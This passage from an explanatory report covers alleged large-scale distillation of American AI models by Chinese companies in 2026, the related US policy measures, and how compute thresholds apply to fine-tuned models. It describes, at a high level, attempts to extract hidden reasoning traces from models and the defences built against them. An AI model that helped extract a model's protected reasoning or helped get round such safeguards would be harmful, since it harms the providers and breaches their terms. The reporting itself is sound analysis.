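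OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time on average, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has updated safeguards, 0.2% of the time. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect around 90% to 99% less data. Both companies are evaluating their own defences, and attackers will change their methods.

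OpenAI considers exact traces especially valuable because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Li, Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments support this, since training on ordinary worked solutions made their model worse and training on long traces made it better. A competitor who sees only final answers therefore lacks the traces, which seem to matter most.

However, hiding traces can't stop anyone from repeating s1, because anyone can download an open-weight reasoning model and get traces from it for free. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's, the student model improved. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised. Hiding traces therefore protects only whatever advantage closed models have over the best open teacher.

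### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. By September it was accusing seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, each a request and a reply.

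| Report | Company | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

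Some of the alleged methods resemble s1's, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. It also says Alibaba's requests made Claude state its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba then used the records for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Those models came after the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models used in the elicitation experiments, so the allegation about Alibaba doesn't affect the results.

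The counts probably overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the replies as its own model's. It also says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's main public accusation concerns a much smaller campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning that began in early July. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during spikes on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that it offered no hard evidence. OpenAI also did not say how often the attempts succeeded. Anthropic bases its attributions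 on internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check any of this. The claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their October models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs is weaker still because it depends largely on anonymous sources.

The US government backed the American companies in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data from American models. The same objection was made to s1's $50 figure. It is fair in principle, although the advisory does not estimate the missing cost.

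The advisory carelessly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek could have used those two models only for later versions. It remains unclear how much the original R1 benefited from American models, beyond the OpenAI-generated answers that DeepSeek has acknowledged were in its pretraining data.

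### Replies and government action

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's architecture instead. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the ministry's spokesperson, who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies.

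Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and common method, and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. The disagreement is about permission. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal. Most of the allegations concern breaches of the companies' terms of use. In July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

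US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the same month that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table". The September advisory recommended that American companies share information about suspected campaigns and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The most concrete measure, in force since 19 November, requires operators of data centres outside the US to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips.

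A cluster just below that threshold could in principle repeat the s1 training run in about 33 seconds and the 800,000-example run in around seven hours. The rule therefore does not limit fine-tuning on traces, though it can limit the pretraining of the next base model.

### Whether cheap elicitation shortens a lead

One view is that strong open-weight models and cheap fine-tuning shorten any lead, because a follower can copy in weeks what a leader spent years developing. ETCentric presented s1 as part of the "commoditization of AI". The most forceful statements of this view now come from people who want to stop such copying. Anthropic says that distillers get powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than if they built them on their own. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one of China's ways around its shortage of computing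 power. Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

Others argue that strong base models, hidden traces and large-scale reinforcement learning preserve the lead. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular tasks. He expects limits on computing power to have a major effect on the big pretraining runs behind flagship models. The Reuters investigation concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Anthropic partly agrees, arguing that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

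The two sides are mostly arguing about distillation with millions of exchanges, far more than minimal elicitation uses. If 1,000 traces were enough to pass on a frontier model's abilities, Alibaba would have had little reason to collect tens of millions. The scale of the alleged campaigns is therefore some evidence that minimal elicitation leaves models well below the frontier, even allowing for the exchanges that served other purposes.

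Events in late 2026 give each side some support. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had delayed it, which suggests that access to American models had been speeding up Chinese development. Another person familiar with the matter said Moonshot has turned to distilling from Google's and Meta's models, which is hard to reconcile with its denial. But according to the same reports, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, and Chinese data centres couldn't make up the shortfall. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the companies have an interest in how the restrictions are perceived.

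After training on the same LIMO examples, Qwen1.5-32B was still far behind Qwen2.5-32B, so someone with good traces but a weak base model gains very little. The methods also need direct access to a model, since steering requires its activations and a fixed opening requires control over its first tokens. How far reasoning ability spreads therefore depends largely on which base models developers release, and only slightly on the price of elicitation.

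### Compute thresholds for modified models

Several laws use training compute to decide which models carry legal duties, which raises the question of how they treat a model modified with little compute. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for the most powerful models.

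A common estimate for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, two for the model's prediction and four for the adjustment that follows. For s1, this gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{18}$$

The same formula gives about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pretraining Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the s1 run |
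|---|---|---|
| EU, a third of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | about 260,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | about 7,400 |
| California, frontier models | $10^{26}$ | about 22 million |

Even the 800,000-example run would be about a tenth of the lower EU figure. California's SB 53 (2025) counts the original training together with the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With all of Qwen's pretraining added, s1's total would still be only about 1/29 of that law's threshold.

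Under these rules, s1 is legally almost the same model as the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from, although it solved nearly twice as many AIME problems. This is reasonable because the rules would be unworkable if every company that fine-tuned a model for its own use took on a developer's duties. And if fine-tuning only brings out abilities the original model already had, that model's developer is in the best position to test for them. That argument is weaker if the abilities came from the teacher, because the EU's one-third test compares the modification only with the student's original training.

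The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which lawmakers later amended, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, $5 million would pay for about 400 runs with 800,000 examples each, or about 300,000 runs the size of s1.
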